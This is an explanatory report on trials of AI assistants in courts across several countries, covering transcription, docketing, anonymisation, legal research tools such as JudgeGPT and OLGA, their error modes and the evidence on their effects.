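# AI assistants in courts: trials in file handling, document search and evidence presentation, and who remains responsible

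## What clerks and judicial assistants do, and what courts have given to AI

An AI assistant for a court is a program that does part of the work around a judge's decision: typing up hearings, checking and sorting new filings, searching the law, finding evidence among the documents, or writing summaries and first drafts. Courts in Pakistan, Québec, California, India, and England and Wales have begun trials of such programs since 2024. In all of these trials the judge still makes the decision, but that decision also depends on work done before the case reaches the judge. Other people have usually received the case, put it in order, read it and condensed it, and a good part of what the judge knows about the dispute comes from them.

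Two kinds of staff do this work. A court clerk receives, registers and manages documents. A judicial assistant, or research attorney in California, is a lawyer whom the court employs to research, summarise and draft for a judge. (The "law clerks" in an American judge's chambers are lawyers too, and assist the judge; they do not run the registry.)

### From filing to ruling

When one company sues another over a contract in a California superior court (a trial court) and the defendant withholds some emails, the plaintiff can file a discovery motion asking the judge to order the defendant to hand them over. Such motions are common and take a lot of work. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) includes an email in which an executive of the Riverside County court listed them among motions "that want to drive us into retirement".

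The plaintiff's lawyer uploads the motion with a legal argument, a sworn statement and exhibits. A court clerk checks the fee, the case number and the form of the papers, and accepts them or sends them back. The clerk then enters the papers in the register, adds them to the case file (everything the parties have submitted in the case) and sets a hearing date before a particular judge. The defendant's opposition and the plaintiff's reply go through the same checks.

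Next the research attorney reads both sides' papers, checks each factual claim against the exhibit that should support it, looks up the statutes and past rulings the lawyers rely on, and searches for ones they missed. The attorney then writes a bench memorandum, a note for the judge on the facts, arguments and law of the pending matter. Many California judges also publish a tentative ruling before the hearing, though they may still change it. The research attorney often writes the first draft of that ruling. In Briefly's *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, Rob Oftring Jr., the Los Angeles court's chief spokesman, says research attorneys and law clerks have long helped judges with summaries, research, analysis and drafting.

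At the hearing the lawyers argue, often against the tentative ruling, while a court reporter or a recording captures what they say. The judge then adopts, changes or drops the tentative ruling and signs an order. A clerk enters the order in the register and sends it to the parties.

Many cases get much less attention than this. If a defendant never responds, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, with no opposing lawyer to point out a missing document. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, research attorneys check these requests in debt cases against more than a dozen statutory requirements before a judge decides. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that they have about four minutes per case. The files in its sample averaged about 55 pages, which leaves a little over four seconds a page.

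### Clerical steps and steps that select

Registering a document, checking a fee and typing up a hearing are clerical steps because each has a right answer, and anyone with the rule or the recording can find a mistake. Legal research, reading the file, and writing the bench memorandum and the draft are different because they involve choosing what to include. A judge who looks up a wrong page number in a memorandum will discover the error, but if the memorandum leaves out the one email that helps the defendant, nothing in it will show the judge that the email is missing.

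The boundary between clerical and judicial work is not clear. If a clerk sends back a filing on the last permitted day, the party may lose the motion, and a transcript that omits a "not" changes the evidence. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of courts in three countries, divides the work into core judicial functions, court management and contact with the public. It classes the routing of cases as management, but triage by urgency as a core judicial function, alongside research and drafting. Classing triage as judicial seems right, since somebody has to judge what is urgent.

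Court leaders tend to set the limit on AI later, at the decision. When the company Learned Hand announced in March 2026 that Los Angeles judges would try its drafting tool, David Slayton, the court's executive officer, said that any exploration of AI was "limited to administrative or research support for judicial officers". But research support involves selecting material. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, would set the limit earlier. He told CalMatters that AI suits routine, repetitive tasks and that he was very hesitant to trust it with the analysis of a case. HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS), which runs the courts of England and Wales, has left open a wider role for AI. O'Reilly (2026) writes in the HMCTS post *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* that AI may in future assist with some aspects of judicial decision-making but will not replace the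 judge in final determinations.

### Language models, retrieval, scanned pages and invented citations

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text. It replies to a request by generating text piece by piece, computing a likely continuation at each point. For example, a trial judge in Pakistan can ask JudgeGPT, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, to improve a paragraph of a judgment. Those models are now well behind the best. They could take in roughly 250 pages at once, according to *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), but a case file can run to thousands.

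Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is one way to address that limit, as well as the problem that a model may not have learned a country's law well. A program first fetches passages from a document collection, and the model then answers from them. JudgeGPT searches Pakistani judgments and statutes and attaches the ten highest-ranked passages to the judge's question. The answer has footnotes, so the judge can open the passages and compare them with the answer.

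RAG makes answers easier to check, but they can still be wrong because the search may return the wrong passages or the model may misstate the right ones. *LegalAssist* (Goyal, 2026) describes an open-source research tool for Indian judgments that ran on GPT-4o-mini or a local Qwen model and was tested on a benchmark, not in a court. Goyal concludes that good retrieval alone does not ensure reliable legal answers. The tool therefore also checks whether a cited passage supports the statement and whether the law is still valid, and it can decline to answer.

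Optical character recognition (OCR) turns scanned pages into text that a program can read. *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (Press Information Bureau, 2026) describes a pilot tool in which India's Supreme Court registry uses OCR to look for defects in electronic filings. OCR errors carry over into any later work that relies on the text. In a Los Angeles debt case, the plaintiff must have sued within four years of the last payment, and many exhibits are scanned images. One misread digit in a year could make a late claim look timely, and a language model working only from the converted text could then reach the wrong result even if its reasoning was sound.

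A hallucination is false or invented content that a model presents as fact. The familiar form in courts is a citation to a ruling that does not exist. On 1 October 2025, the Superior Court of Québec imposed a $5,000 penalty over eight hallucinated citations in the Specter Aviation case. *Quand l'IA s'invite au tribunal* (Petit and Deschênes, 2025) describes the case for other lawyers. Judges have made such mistakes too. CalMatters reported that the US Senate has investigated federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey over decisions drafted with generative AI that contained serious factual errors.

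### Why courts are trying these tools

The most obvious reason courts give work to AI is that they have too many cases and too few people. Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024, about 82 percent of them in the trial courts, and has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 inhabitants. Mehmood and colleagues compare that rate with 8 in Brazil, 22 in the European Union and 30 in England and Wales. The Pakistani judges in their study reported spending 16.2 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments, and another 11.5 on administration.

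India has a backlog of more than 50 million cases, according to *Calls for guardrails as AI enters Indian courts* (Patel, 2026). *The Digital Transformation of the Indian Judiciary* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau, reports that filings and disposals have both nearly tripled since 2014, and that courts dispose of more cases each year than they receive. If that is correct, the backlog is a bigger problem than new filings.

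According to figures Learned Hand gave with its announcement, Los Angeles receives about 1.2 million new cases a year and has nearly 600 judicial officers, or about 2,000 cases for each officer. Court staff manually review up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year. Worledge and colleagues concede that more reviewers would help, but say that debt collection filings are rising and that debt buyers may use AI to file still more. Shlomo Klapper, who founded Learned Hand and sells an AI clerk, argues more confidently that hiring will not keep pace, so every judge and staff attorney needs one. The caseload figures show that courts need more capacity, but not that a drafting tool would provide it.

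Québec's judges had a different reason. Several were already using ChatGPT and other consumer tools on their own, with no institutional rules to protect confidentiality or independence, and the court wanted a controlled setting to find out what such tools were good for. Only one of the 13 judges who answered the main opening survey had never used AI, according to the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). These judges were volunteers, so the bench as a whole may well have had less experience with AI. Still, if a court in this position doesn't provide an official tool, some of its judges will use unofficial ones.

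### The trials so far

In England and Wales, HMCTS (2026) says it is exploring AI for transcription, case summaries, search and anonymisation, and cites growing demand across courts and tribunals. The most visible trial is of transcription. The Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts* describes a pilot in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, and the Ministry of Justice has announced a study of the same tool for Crown Court transcripts. Pakistan's trial is the oldest in the table below. *Courts of Tomorrow Experimental Design* (2024) reports that 979 judges signed up in its first wave in February 2024 and about half received access immediately.

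In the table, "live use" means that judges or staff used the tool on current work, "closed cases" means that they used it on cases already decided, and "simulation" means that other people stood in for court staff. A dash means that the organisers did not give that detail.

| Place | Tool and model | Task | Users | Start | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, Immigration and Asylum Chamber | Justice Transcribe (model —) | Hearing transcripts and case notes | Judges | — | Live use, pilot | Justice AI Unit |
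| England and Wales, Crown Court | Justice Transcribe (model —) | Official transcripts | Ministry of Justice | April 2026 (announcement) | Announced study | Ministry of Justice |
| Los Angeles | Learned Hand (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models) | Research, summaries, draft tentative rulings | Six judges and their research attorneys | February 2026 | Closed cases, according to the court | CalMatters |
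| Riverside | Learned Hand (same mix) | Research memos | Seven civil and probate attorneys | February 2026 (agreement) | Pilot, live or closed unclear | CalMatters |
| Los Angeles | Default Assistant (LLM, version —) | Checking default judgment requests | 66 law students | July 2026 (publication) | Simulation on closed cases | Worledge and colleagues |
| Québec | Nine agents in Microsoft Copilot Studio (model —) | Revision, translation, search of legislation | 22 judges | 8 December 2025 | Live use with limits, ended 16 March 2026 | Superior Court of Québec |
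| Pakistan | JudgeGPT (GPT-4 family) | Legal research and drafting | Trial judges | February 2024 | Live use | Mehmood and colleagues |
| India | LegRAA (model —) | Legal research and document analysis | Judges | — | Pilot, live or closed unclear | Press Information Bureau |
| India | Digital Courts 2.1 (model —) | Case management, dictation, translation | Judges | — | Pilot, live or closed unclear | Press Information Bureau |
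| India, Supreme Court | Filing-defect tool from IIT Madras (model —) | Flagging defects in petitions | 200 lawyers with prototype access | — | Pilot prototype | Press Information Bureau |

The entries for Los Angeles and Québec need qualification. A spokesperson for the Los Angeles court told CalMatters that testing there uses motions judges have already decided, but the contract also permits tests on live cases. In Québec, "live use" covers judges' daily work, except that the court told them not to give the agents confidential or personal information from ongoing cases. That trial did not lead straight to a permanent tool. The Cour supérieure du Québec's September guidelines for judges, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), deal particularly with situations where a court has no authorised tool of its own.

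Courts in Brazil and China have gone further in making AI part of ordinary operations, so they are harder to enter in a table of dated trials. Ferrari and colleagues describe Brazilian courts that build their own generative systems under national rules, which forbid some uses, such as predicting reoffending from personality traits. Chinese courts have software that finds similar past cases and, in some settings, drafts judgments.

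India's Legal Research Analysis Assistant (LegRAA) comes from the National Informatics Centre, the government's information technology agency. It analyses documents, extracts legal references and organises research material for judges. Officials describe it as strictly a research aid that does not recommend outcomes or draft judgments autonomously. Arjun Ram Meghwal, the minister of state for law and justice, told the lower house of parliament on 31 July 2026 that it was in pilot testing (IANS, 2026, *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India*). The Supreme Court and the high courts set the policies for its use. The government has set aside 535.7 million rupees for AI and other new technology in the current phase of its court programme, less than one percent of that phase's budget. The government's briefings of February and August 2026 give no accuracy figures for LegRAA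 and do not identify the judges who are testing it.

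## Sorting, transcribing and filing court documents

Courts use AI for four tasks close to clerical work: transcribing speech, answering staff questions, removing names from judgments, and sorting new filings. Courts could count a tool's mistakes in most of this work, but few have published such counts.

### Speech into text

Transcription software usually turns sound into text in several steps. Schleswig-Holstein, a German state, plans to test a package of several models for its local courts. The *Grundlagenpapier KI 2026* (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, 2026), a survey of court AI by the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts, lists the models. Whisper turns sound into words, Pyannote separates the speakers, and Llama 3, a language model from 2024, can tidy or condense the result. In January 2026 the state was still waiting for the contract it needed to begin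 a two-month test.

Justice Transcribe, the tool in the UK's Immigration and Asylum Chamber, also turns the evidence, arguments and oral decisions at a hearing into structured case notes and hearing documents, which the judge uses to prepare the written decision. The tool has moved from a pilot to a national rollout across the chamber under the name Judicial Transcribe, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, which has usage figures up to mid-September 2026.

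The published evidence for that step is thin. The government's AI action plan described the early findings as "encouraging", the Law Gazette reported. The Justice AI Unit's *Our Work* lists "pilot signals" such as less manual note-taking and faster case notes, with no figures. The explorer calls the pilots successful but gives no accuracy rate or measured time saving and does not name the model. The government's transparency standard requires a public record of how the tool works, which is still in preparation.

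The usual accuracy figure for a transcript is the word error rate (WER). An evaluator compares the software's text with a careful human transcript and counts the words that the software substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). If the human transcript has N words, then

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a witness says, "When the police came to our house that evening, I didn't tell them where my brother and his friend were." If the software writes "did" for "didn't", it gets one word in 20 wrong, a word error rate (WER) of 5 percent for the sentence. Over a hearing of 10,000 words with no other mistake, the WER is an excellent 0.01 percent, yet the transcript now wrongly records that the witness told the police where the two were. A transcript of the same hearing that is perfect except for 50 missing "ums" has a WER fifty times higher but misleads nobody. To know whether its transcripts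 are safe, a court therefore needs a separate count of errors in negations, names, dates and amounts. It also needs to check the case notes, because WER covers only the transcript, and a summary of an accurate transcript can still be wrong.

A judge who has just heard the witness may notice that "did" is wrong. But the pilots replaced the judge's handwritten notes, which used to be a second record of the hearing. A judge who writes the decision three weeks later may have only the software's version and the audio, if the tribunal kept it. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Proceedings*, wider use would require people to review the transcripts and the courts to define their status as evidence. The explorer's entry on the rollout mentions neither condition.

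These conditions matter more for the planned Crown Court study, because many readers of an official transcript were never in the courtroom and have no notes or memory of their own to check it against. The Victims' Commissioner welcomed the study because transcripts help victims and families understand what happened in court.

More figures are available for the probation service, where staff use Justice Transcribe to write up meetings with offenders, but they mostly measure use. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) reports over 800,000 summarised meetings between October 2025 and early June 2026, and an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 from staff who chose to leave one. Its estimate of about 133,000 hours saved multiplies the number of meetings by ten minutes, which the service describes as a broad operational assumption. The same release forecasts that the tool will reduce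 workload by around 450,000 hours a year. In June 2026 the Law Gazette, in a report that also covered planned AI assistants for the Crown Court, quoted the ministry as saying that the tool could free up 18,750 calendar days a year. This saving, which is for probation rather than the courts, has not been measured and appears to be the same forecast, since 450,000 hours divided by 24 is 18,750.

India's Digital Courts 2.1 has an easier task, which is to type orders and judgments as a judge dictates them. The judge is the only speaker, knows what the text should say and can correct it before signing. The software can also translate the text into another language. Mistakes are most likely in names, section numbers and small words such as "not", and translation can add errors that a judge who reads only one of the two languages will miss. The National Informatics Centre built the tool in Pune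 as part of a case management platform. The tool was still in pilot testing on 31 July 2026, according to *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India*, which gives no error rate.

Every German state uses or has used the dictation program Dragon, and the presidents of the higher regional courts (Oberlandesgerichte) describe speech recognition as standard equipment for court staff. Transcription of whole hearings, where several people speak and talk over each other, is mostly still being tested in Germany.

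### Staff questions and names in judgments

Court staff often have to look up how to handle an unusual application or which form applies. HMCTS has piloted a retrieval-augmented assistant that answers their questions from more than 300 internal documents, giving a short summary and citing the source. The Law Gazette quotes the government's finding, without figures, that staff could access and digest the information they needed more quickly. In 2025 HMCTS was looking for ways to extend the assistant. The ministry's later selection of case studies does not include it, so its current status is unclear.

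The citation lets a clerk check the answer, but it gives less protection against outdated guidance. If the collection holds both the 2023 and the 2026 version of a fee rule and the search retrieves the older one, the answer will be wrong even if it summarises and cites that version accurately. A clerk who relies on it may then repeat the mistake in every similar case that week. German courts have started with a narrower subject. In four court districts of Rhineland-Palatinate, an assistant called eManuel helps staff use the electronic case file software, and a wrong answer mostly wastes the employee's own time.

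Before a court publishes a judgment, someone has to anonymise it by removing the names, addresses and other details that identify people. Software marks the passages that look like personal data and either blacks them out or replaces them with stand-ins, for example by changing "Anna Weber" to "the claimant W." throughout. It can miss a name, which exposes a person, or remove too much, which can make the reasoning hard to follow. Even with every name removed, a judgment about the only paediatrician in a small town still identifies the doctor.

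Germany has two anonymisation tools in live use. IBM developed JANO with Baden-Württemberg and Hesse. The civil divisions of Baden-Württemberg's ordinary courts have used it since December 2025, while Hesse is still piloting it. ALeKS, from Bavaria and Lower Saxony, also writes headnotes, the short statements of law printed above a judgment. JANO took longer than its sponsors expected. Baden-Württemberg's justice ministry had promised the state parliament anonymisation at the push of a button and expected to finish testing in the first half of 2024 (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Justiz*, 2023).

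A university is to develop Berlin's tool for removing names from judgments, but the court must first settle whether it may give the university judgments that still contain the names. The German project list records the status of all these tools but not how often they miss names, which people in published judgments would most want to know.

### Filings that no clerk reads

In many American courts, lawyers upload their filings as PDFs, and a clerk dockets each one by entering it in the register of the right case under the right description. Automated docketing software does most of this work. It reads the PDF, using optical character recognition if it is a scan, and predicts the document type, such as an answer or a motion to dismiss. It extracts the case number and the parties' names, looks for a matching case, and checks the court's requirements, such as a signature. Robotic process automation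 (RPA), a script that fills in on-screen forms as a person would, then enters the result. Filings that the software cannot place go to a clerk.

Florida's county clerks were early users. In Okaloosa County, a "Clerk Bot" took about two minutes to enter a filing that took a person seven, according to early test results in the Court Technology Bulletin (2017). Palm Beach County began the same year. *On the Docket*, published by the vendor Tyler Technologies, reports that the county now automates more than 50,000 documents a month and that people review about half of them. The Palm Beach County Clerk's *Clerk's Office Recognized for Embracing AI* (2025) confirms that the office uses AI to process court records and index documents. It also says that AI performs a much less clerical task, reviewing applications for indigency status from people who say they are too poor to pay court costs.

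The most informative account of accuracy comes from Texas. *Improving document processing with automation*, by the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), an American non-profit, describes software that checks whether electronic filings meet the minimum standards for acceptance. The software started with a single type of case and got about 60 percent right. As staff reviewed and corrected its decisions, and each clerk's office fed its own data into its own model, the rate rose to almost 95 percent. The NCSC calls this better than human performance but gives no human error rate and does not explain who decided what was right.

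Savings across a whole office look smaller than the savings on a single entry, perhaps because typing was never the largest part of the work. Tyler Technologies' *Vision and Control* reports that in Fulton County, Georgia, administrative work fell by 5 to 10 percent and the time until acceptance by 8 to 12 percent. Tyler is a vendor reporting on its own customer, so these figures may overstate the savings. The German state of Hesse tested an RPA tool called Emma at two local courts for about a year and decided against a wider rollout because the gains were marginal. In Texas, one court's software at first accepted filings all weekend, and on Monday staff found two and a half days' worth waiting for the next step. The court now runs it only during business hours.

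### The confidence threshold

This kind of software usually gives each answer a confidence score, such as a number between 0 and 1. The court picks a threshold. The software dockets filings that score above it without review and sends the rest to a clerk.

The following figures are invented, except that the overall accuracy of 95 percent resembles the Texas result. A court receives 10,000 filings, and the software would misfile 500 of them if nobody looked. Its scores are informative, so the mistakes are concentrated among the low ones:

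| Confidence score | Filings | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 5,000 | 10 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 2,500 | 40 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 1,500 | 150 |
| Below 0.80 | 1,000 | 300 |

A clerk needs three minutes to review a filing. The next table shows the result for each threshold, first if clerks catch every mistake they see and then if they miss one in ten.

| Threshold | Filings a clerk reviews | Staff hours | Misfiled, perfect clerks | Misfiled, clerks miss 1 in 10 |
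|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 10,000 | 500 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 5,000 | 250 | 10 | 59 |
| 0.95 | 2,500 | 125 | 50 | 95 |
| 0.80 | 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 230 |
| Review nothing | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

If clerks catch every mistake in the documents they review, lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 saves 125 hours and misfiles 40 more documents, or about three hours saved for each extra mistake. Lowering it again to 0.80 saves another 75 hours but misfiles 150 more, or half an hour for each. Whether saving half an hour of a clerk's time justifies misfiling one more document depends on what happens to the party as a result. Automation looks somewhat better in the last column, where clerks miss one mistake in ten. Reviewing everything then still leaves 50 misfiled documents, and a threshold of 0.99 adds only nine more while halving the work.

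All of this depends on the scores matching the actual error rates. If filings that score 0.99 are wrong one time in twenty, the second row of the table is incorrect. A court can find this out only if people check a random sample of the filings that went through without review, and repeat the check when the software or the forms change. Palm Beach County's figures imply that around 25,000 documents a month go through without a person looking at them. Even at 0.2 percent, the error rate in the example's top band, 50 of those would be wrong every month.

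A single threshold is also too crude. The software vendor VIDIZMO recommends that courts set a separate threshold for each field according to the consequences of a mistake. If the software mislabels an answer as a "notice", the next reader can still find it in the right case, but if the software files it in the wrong case, it may go unread.

Suppose a woman who is sued over a credit card debt files her answer a week before the deadline, but the software misreads one digit of the case number and dockets the answer in a stranger's case. After the deadline passes, the plaintiff asks for a default judgment, and everyone who checks her file correctly finds no answer in it. She may first hear of the judgment when her employer starts withholding part of her wages. To ask the court to set it aside, she has to find out what happened and file the right motion, probably without a lawyer.

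A wrongly rejected filing is easier to fix than one accepted into the wrong case, because the party can learn of the rejection. Under a Florida rule reproduced by FindLaw, clerks must docket a filing unless it has one of a short list of defects. A defective filing waits in a correction queue for 30 days, during which the party can correct it, abandon it or ask for review of the clerk's action. No such queue exists for a document that the software has accepted into the wrong case. Courts that let software act alone should therefore demand more certainty about the case number than about anything else. They should also be slow to let it reject filings. The vendor File & ServeXpress offers rejection by software as the second phase of its product, after a first phase in which the software only points out problems to staff.

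### Sorting appeals and mass claims

Brazil's Supreme Court introduced Victor in 2019 to help sort appeals by legal issue. The court hears certain appeals only if they raise an issue that matters beyond the parties, a requirement called general repercussion. Victor runs OCR on incoming cases, identifies the main documents in each file, and flags appeals that may involve one of 28 themes the court has already recognised. It returns "inconclusive" when its confidence is low, and a civil servant makes the final decision whatever the output. The 28 themes were those with enough past rulings to train on, so Victor could not be expected to recognise a new one. Ferrari and colleagues give no error rate and do not say whether the court still relies on the sorting, which they describe partly in the past tense. The court has since launched MARIA, a generative tool for summaries and headnotes.

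German courts have turned to such tools for mass claims, in which thousands of people sue over the same thing with nearly identical papers. In 2022, IBM and the Frankfurt local court built Frauke (officially FraUKe), a demonstrator meant to help judges word their judgments on compensation for delayed and cancelled flights. The presidents' list of April 2026 records the project as completed, not as in use. The Cologne local court has a simpler tool in live use, a search function without any AI that recognises flight claims and copies the parties' names and addresses into the case system. The presidents want more fixed-rule automation like this because staff can follow exactly what it does.

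OLGA has gone furthest and has been in live use at the higher regional courts of Stuttgart and Karlsruhe, on appeals by car buyers who say manufacturers cheated in diesel emissions tests. In 2023 more than 13,000 of these appeals were pending in Stuttgart, and the documents in one appeal could exceed 180 pages. *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called 'Dieselgate' scandal* (Spoenle, 2026) describes how OLGA reads the first judgment, the grounds of appeal and the response, and extracts details the judges have specified, such as the engine type, the emissions standard and whether the manufacturer recalled the car. OLGA then assigns the appeal to a group the judges have defined. A judge can list all appeals with the same engine and lawyers and hear them on one day, or have the details inserted into a standard decision.

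Each extracted detail links to the place in the document where OLGA found it. If the documents contradict each other, the program presents what it found and leaves the classification to the judge. This is better than a confidence score alone because the judge can see why the case is doubtful.

In June 2023 Germany's Federal Court of Justice changed the law so that buyers could recover 5 to 15 percent of the purchase price even if the manufacturer had not acted intentionally. Courts had to take account of the buyer's use of the car and its remaining value. If a buyer paid €30,000, has had €16,000 worth of driving and owns a car worth €15,000, the use and remaining value total €31,000. That is more than the price, so no damage remains and the court can reject the appeal without a hearing. The project team extended OLGA to fetch the car's current value from a commercial database and do this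 calculation with the judges' formula. Although the arithmetic is clerical, its result largely determines who gets a hearing, so OLGA's task moved closer to the decision itself. If OLGA misread the price as €36,000, the same buyer would appear to have a claim.

The courts tried the new procedure in 2024 on at most 100 cases for each of the four specialised panels, then extended it to all pending appeals. Of more than 28,000 appeals filed, fewer than 5,000 were left in autumn 2025. Spoenle, who writes as an insider, gives OLGA part of the credit, and the judges had told the ministry in 2023 that the backlog would otherwise take many years to clear. But the 2023 ruling also settled the main legal question, and the number of diesel claims fell in 2025. Without a comparable court that worked by hand, nobody can tell how much the software reduced the backlog. Neither Spoenle nor the ministry reports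 how often OLGA extracts a wrong value, although the judges who checked its links against the documents could have counted the errors.

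## Searching statutes and past rulings: the national trial in Pakistan

A judge cannot easily see what is missing from legal research or a bench memorandum. Trial judges in Pakistan have used JudgeGPT for legal research on live cases since early 2024. Sultan Mehmood, Christoph Goessmann and Elliott Ash built it with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges, and tested it in an experiment with 1,559 judges. The results, which Mehmood and colleagues published in July 2026, are the most extensive evidence so far on how a research tool changes the work of courts.

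### From question to footnotes

JudgeGPT searches 129,235 documents: 943 statutes and 128,292 rulings from 1900 to 2024. The collection is almost entirely case law, unlike the legislation that Québec gave its agents to search. About 85 percent of the rulings come from easylaw.ai, a database Pakistani judges commonly use when drafting judgments. The rest come from the Supreme Court and the high courts of Lahore and Sindh.

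Before anyone asks a question, the program cuts each document into passages of about 1,000 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and 1,000 tokens fill about two pages. Each passage after the first starts with the last 128 tokens of the one before, so that a sentence at the cut usually appears whole in at least one passage. Because of this overlap, a ruling of 10,000 tokens becomes 12 passages instead of 10.

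JudgeGPT picks search terms from a judge's question, ranks the passages and adds the ten best to the question. These come to about 10,000 tokens, which leaves plenty of room for the earlier conversation and any document the judge has pasted in. A standing instruction, which judges cannot see or change, requires the model to answer from the supplied material and current Pakistani law, and to "only cite cases given to you". The model cites these cases in footnotes.

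The instruction makes invented citations less likely but cannot prevent them, because the model can still draw on its training. In *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by Telkom University, Ash argues that more intelligent models are not enough to fix hallucinations, and that the model must search and verify its sources. That is plausible, but the researchers have not published a hallucination rate for JudgeGPT.

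Splitting the documents into passages causes a different problem. If a ruling states a rule in its third passage and an exception in its ninth, the search may return only the rule. The judge can open the full ruling, but is unlikely to do so without a reason to suspect an exception.

### How the search ranks passages

JudgeGPT ranks passages with BM25 ("Best Matching 25"), a standard formula for keyword search. It counts how often the search words appear in a passage and gives rare words more weight. A common version is:

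score = sum over all search words of IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the passage, L is the length of the passage and A is the average length. N is the number of passages in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is high for words that few passages contain. The constant k, often 1.2, controls how quickly further repetitions stop adding to the score, and b, often 0.75, controls how much the formula penalises long passages. Mehmood and colleagues do not report their settings. JudgeGPT's passages are nearly all the same length, so L / A is close to 1 and each word's contribution is approximately IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k).

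Suppose a judge has to decide whether a landlord can evict a tenant who stopped paying rent, and JudgeGPT searches 1,000 passages for "tenant", "default" and "eviction". In this invented example, "tenant" appears in 100 passages and gets a weight of 2.30, "default" appears in 50 and gets 2.99, and "eviction" appears in 20 and gets 3.89. With k at 1.2, the formula multiplies a word's weight by 1.00 if the word appears once in a passage, 1.38 if it appears twice, 1.57 for three times, 1.77 for five times and only 1.96 for ten times.

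| Passage | "tenant" | "default" | "eviction" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A court evicts a tenant over unpaid rent | 3 | 2 | 1 | 11.6 |
| A borrower falls behind on a bank loan | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5.3 |
| A tenant sues over repairs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| A "lessee" faces "ejectment" for "non-payment" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score of the top passage is 2.30 × 1.57 + 2.99 × 1.38 + 3.89 × 1.00 = 11.6. The passage about the bank loan ranks above the one about repairs because "default" is rarer than "tenant", although neither helps the judge. The last passage decides the judge's exact question but uses none of the search words, so it scores zero. If ten other passages each contain at least one search word, the model never receives this one. It writes a fluent answer from the passages it receives. Every footnote may be accurate, but a judge who checks them all will still not learn of the missing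 ruling.

JudgeGPT can avoid this if it includes "lessee" and "ejectment" in its search terms. Mehmood and colleagues do not report how often it does, or how often the search finds the rulings it should. Many newer tools add a search by meaning, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages on the same subject get similar lists. Such a search would probably match "lessee" with "tenant", but it is less dependable than BM25 for exact references such as section numbers. Current models can also search several times with different words before they answer. Even then, someone has to check whether a ruling still stands. BM25 does not account for that or for which court gave the ruling, so it can rank a trial court's ruling above one from the Supreme Court.

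### Three groups of judges

All the judges in the experiment were volunteers, and they made up about half of Pakistan's trial judges. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. Demand for the tool was high, and at the academy's request most judges went into the group that received both the tool and a course on how to use it.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
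| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work | March 2024 (487), September 2024 (492), February 2025 (218) |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general | February 2025 |
| No tool | 182 | No | Technology and law in general | February 2025 |

Ash taught the targeted course in six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and learned to check its answers against the sources. The generic course was just as long and covered legal research, machine learning and AI bias, but not how to use JudgeGPT.

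Judges with targeted training logged in about 56 times and sent 212 prompts, while judges with generic training logged in about 10 times and sent 25. Part of this gap arose because most of the targeted-training group had the tool at least five months earlier and their course included five assignments that required AI. A fairer comparison counts from the week each judge received access. By week 40, judges with targeted training had logged in nearly 60 times and sent more than 200 prompts each, against about 20 logins and fewer than 50 prompts with generic training. The gap kept widening long after the three-week course, so the assignments cannot explain all of it, and access alone evidently did little to change how judges worked.

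Many of the trained judges also seem to have stopped using the platform regularly. The number of monthly users peaked at 692 in March 2025 and was 234 in May 2026, when there were 1,531 registered accounts. Some judges may have moved to commercial chatbots, which improved a great deal in those two years, but the platform's records cannot show whether they did.

In the follow-up survey, 55 percent of the no-tool group said they used GPT or another AI system in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. Targeted training raised that share by about 13 percentage points. The experiment therefore compares JudgeGPT and its course with whatever AI the judges would otherwise have used, not with work done without AI.

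Only the 218 judges who joined the targeted group in February 2025 started at the same time as the two smaller groups. When Mehmood and colleagues compared these judges alone with the no-tool group, the rise in frequent AI use was about 8 points, which could be due to chance. The effect of training on JudgeGPT use is much better established than its effect on overall AI use.

### What the judges asked for

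The researchers had a language model sort the judges' conversations by task, based on the prompts alone. The table shows the share of a judge's conversations devoted to each task, averaged across 805 judges.

| Task | Average share |
|---|---|
| General legal questions, without case facts or a request for citations | 39.7% |
| Improving a text the judge supplied | 16.7% |
| Writing a new text, such as a bail order | 15.2% |
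| Finding statutes or precedents | 11.8% |
| Suggesting how to decide a particular case | 7.8% |
| Summarising a pasted document or answering questions about it | 4.2% |
| Personal and other use | 2.0% |
| Criticising legal reasoning | 1.5% |
| Translation | 1.1% |

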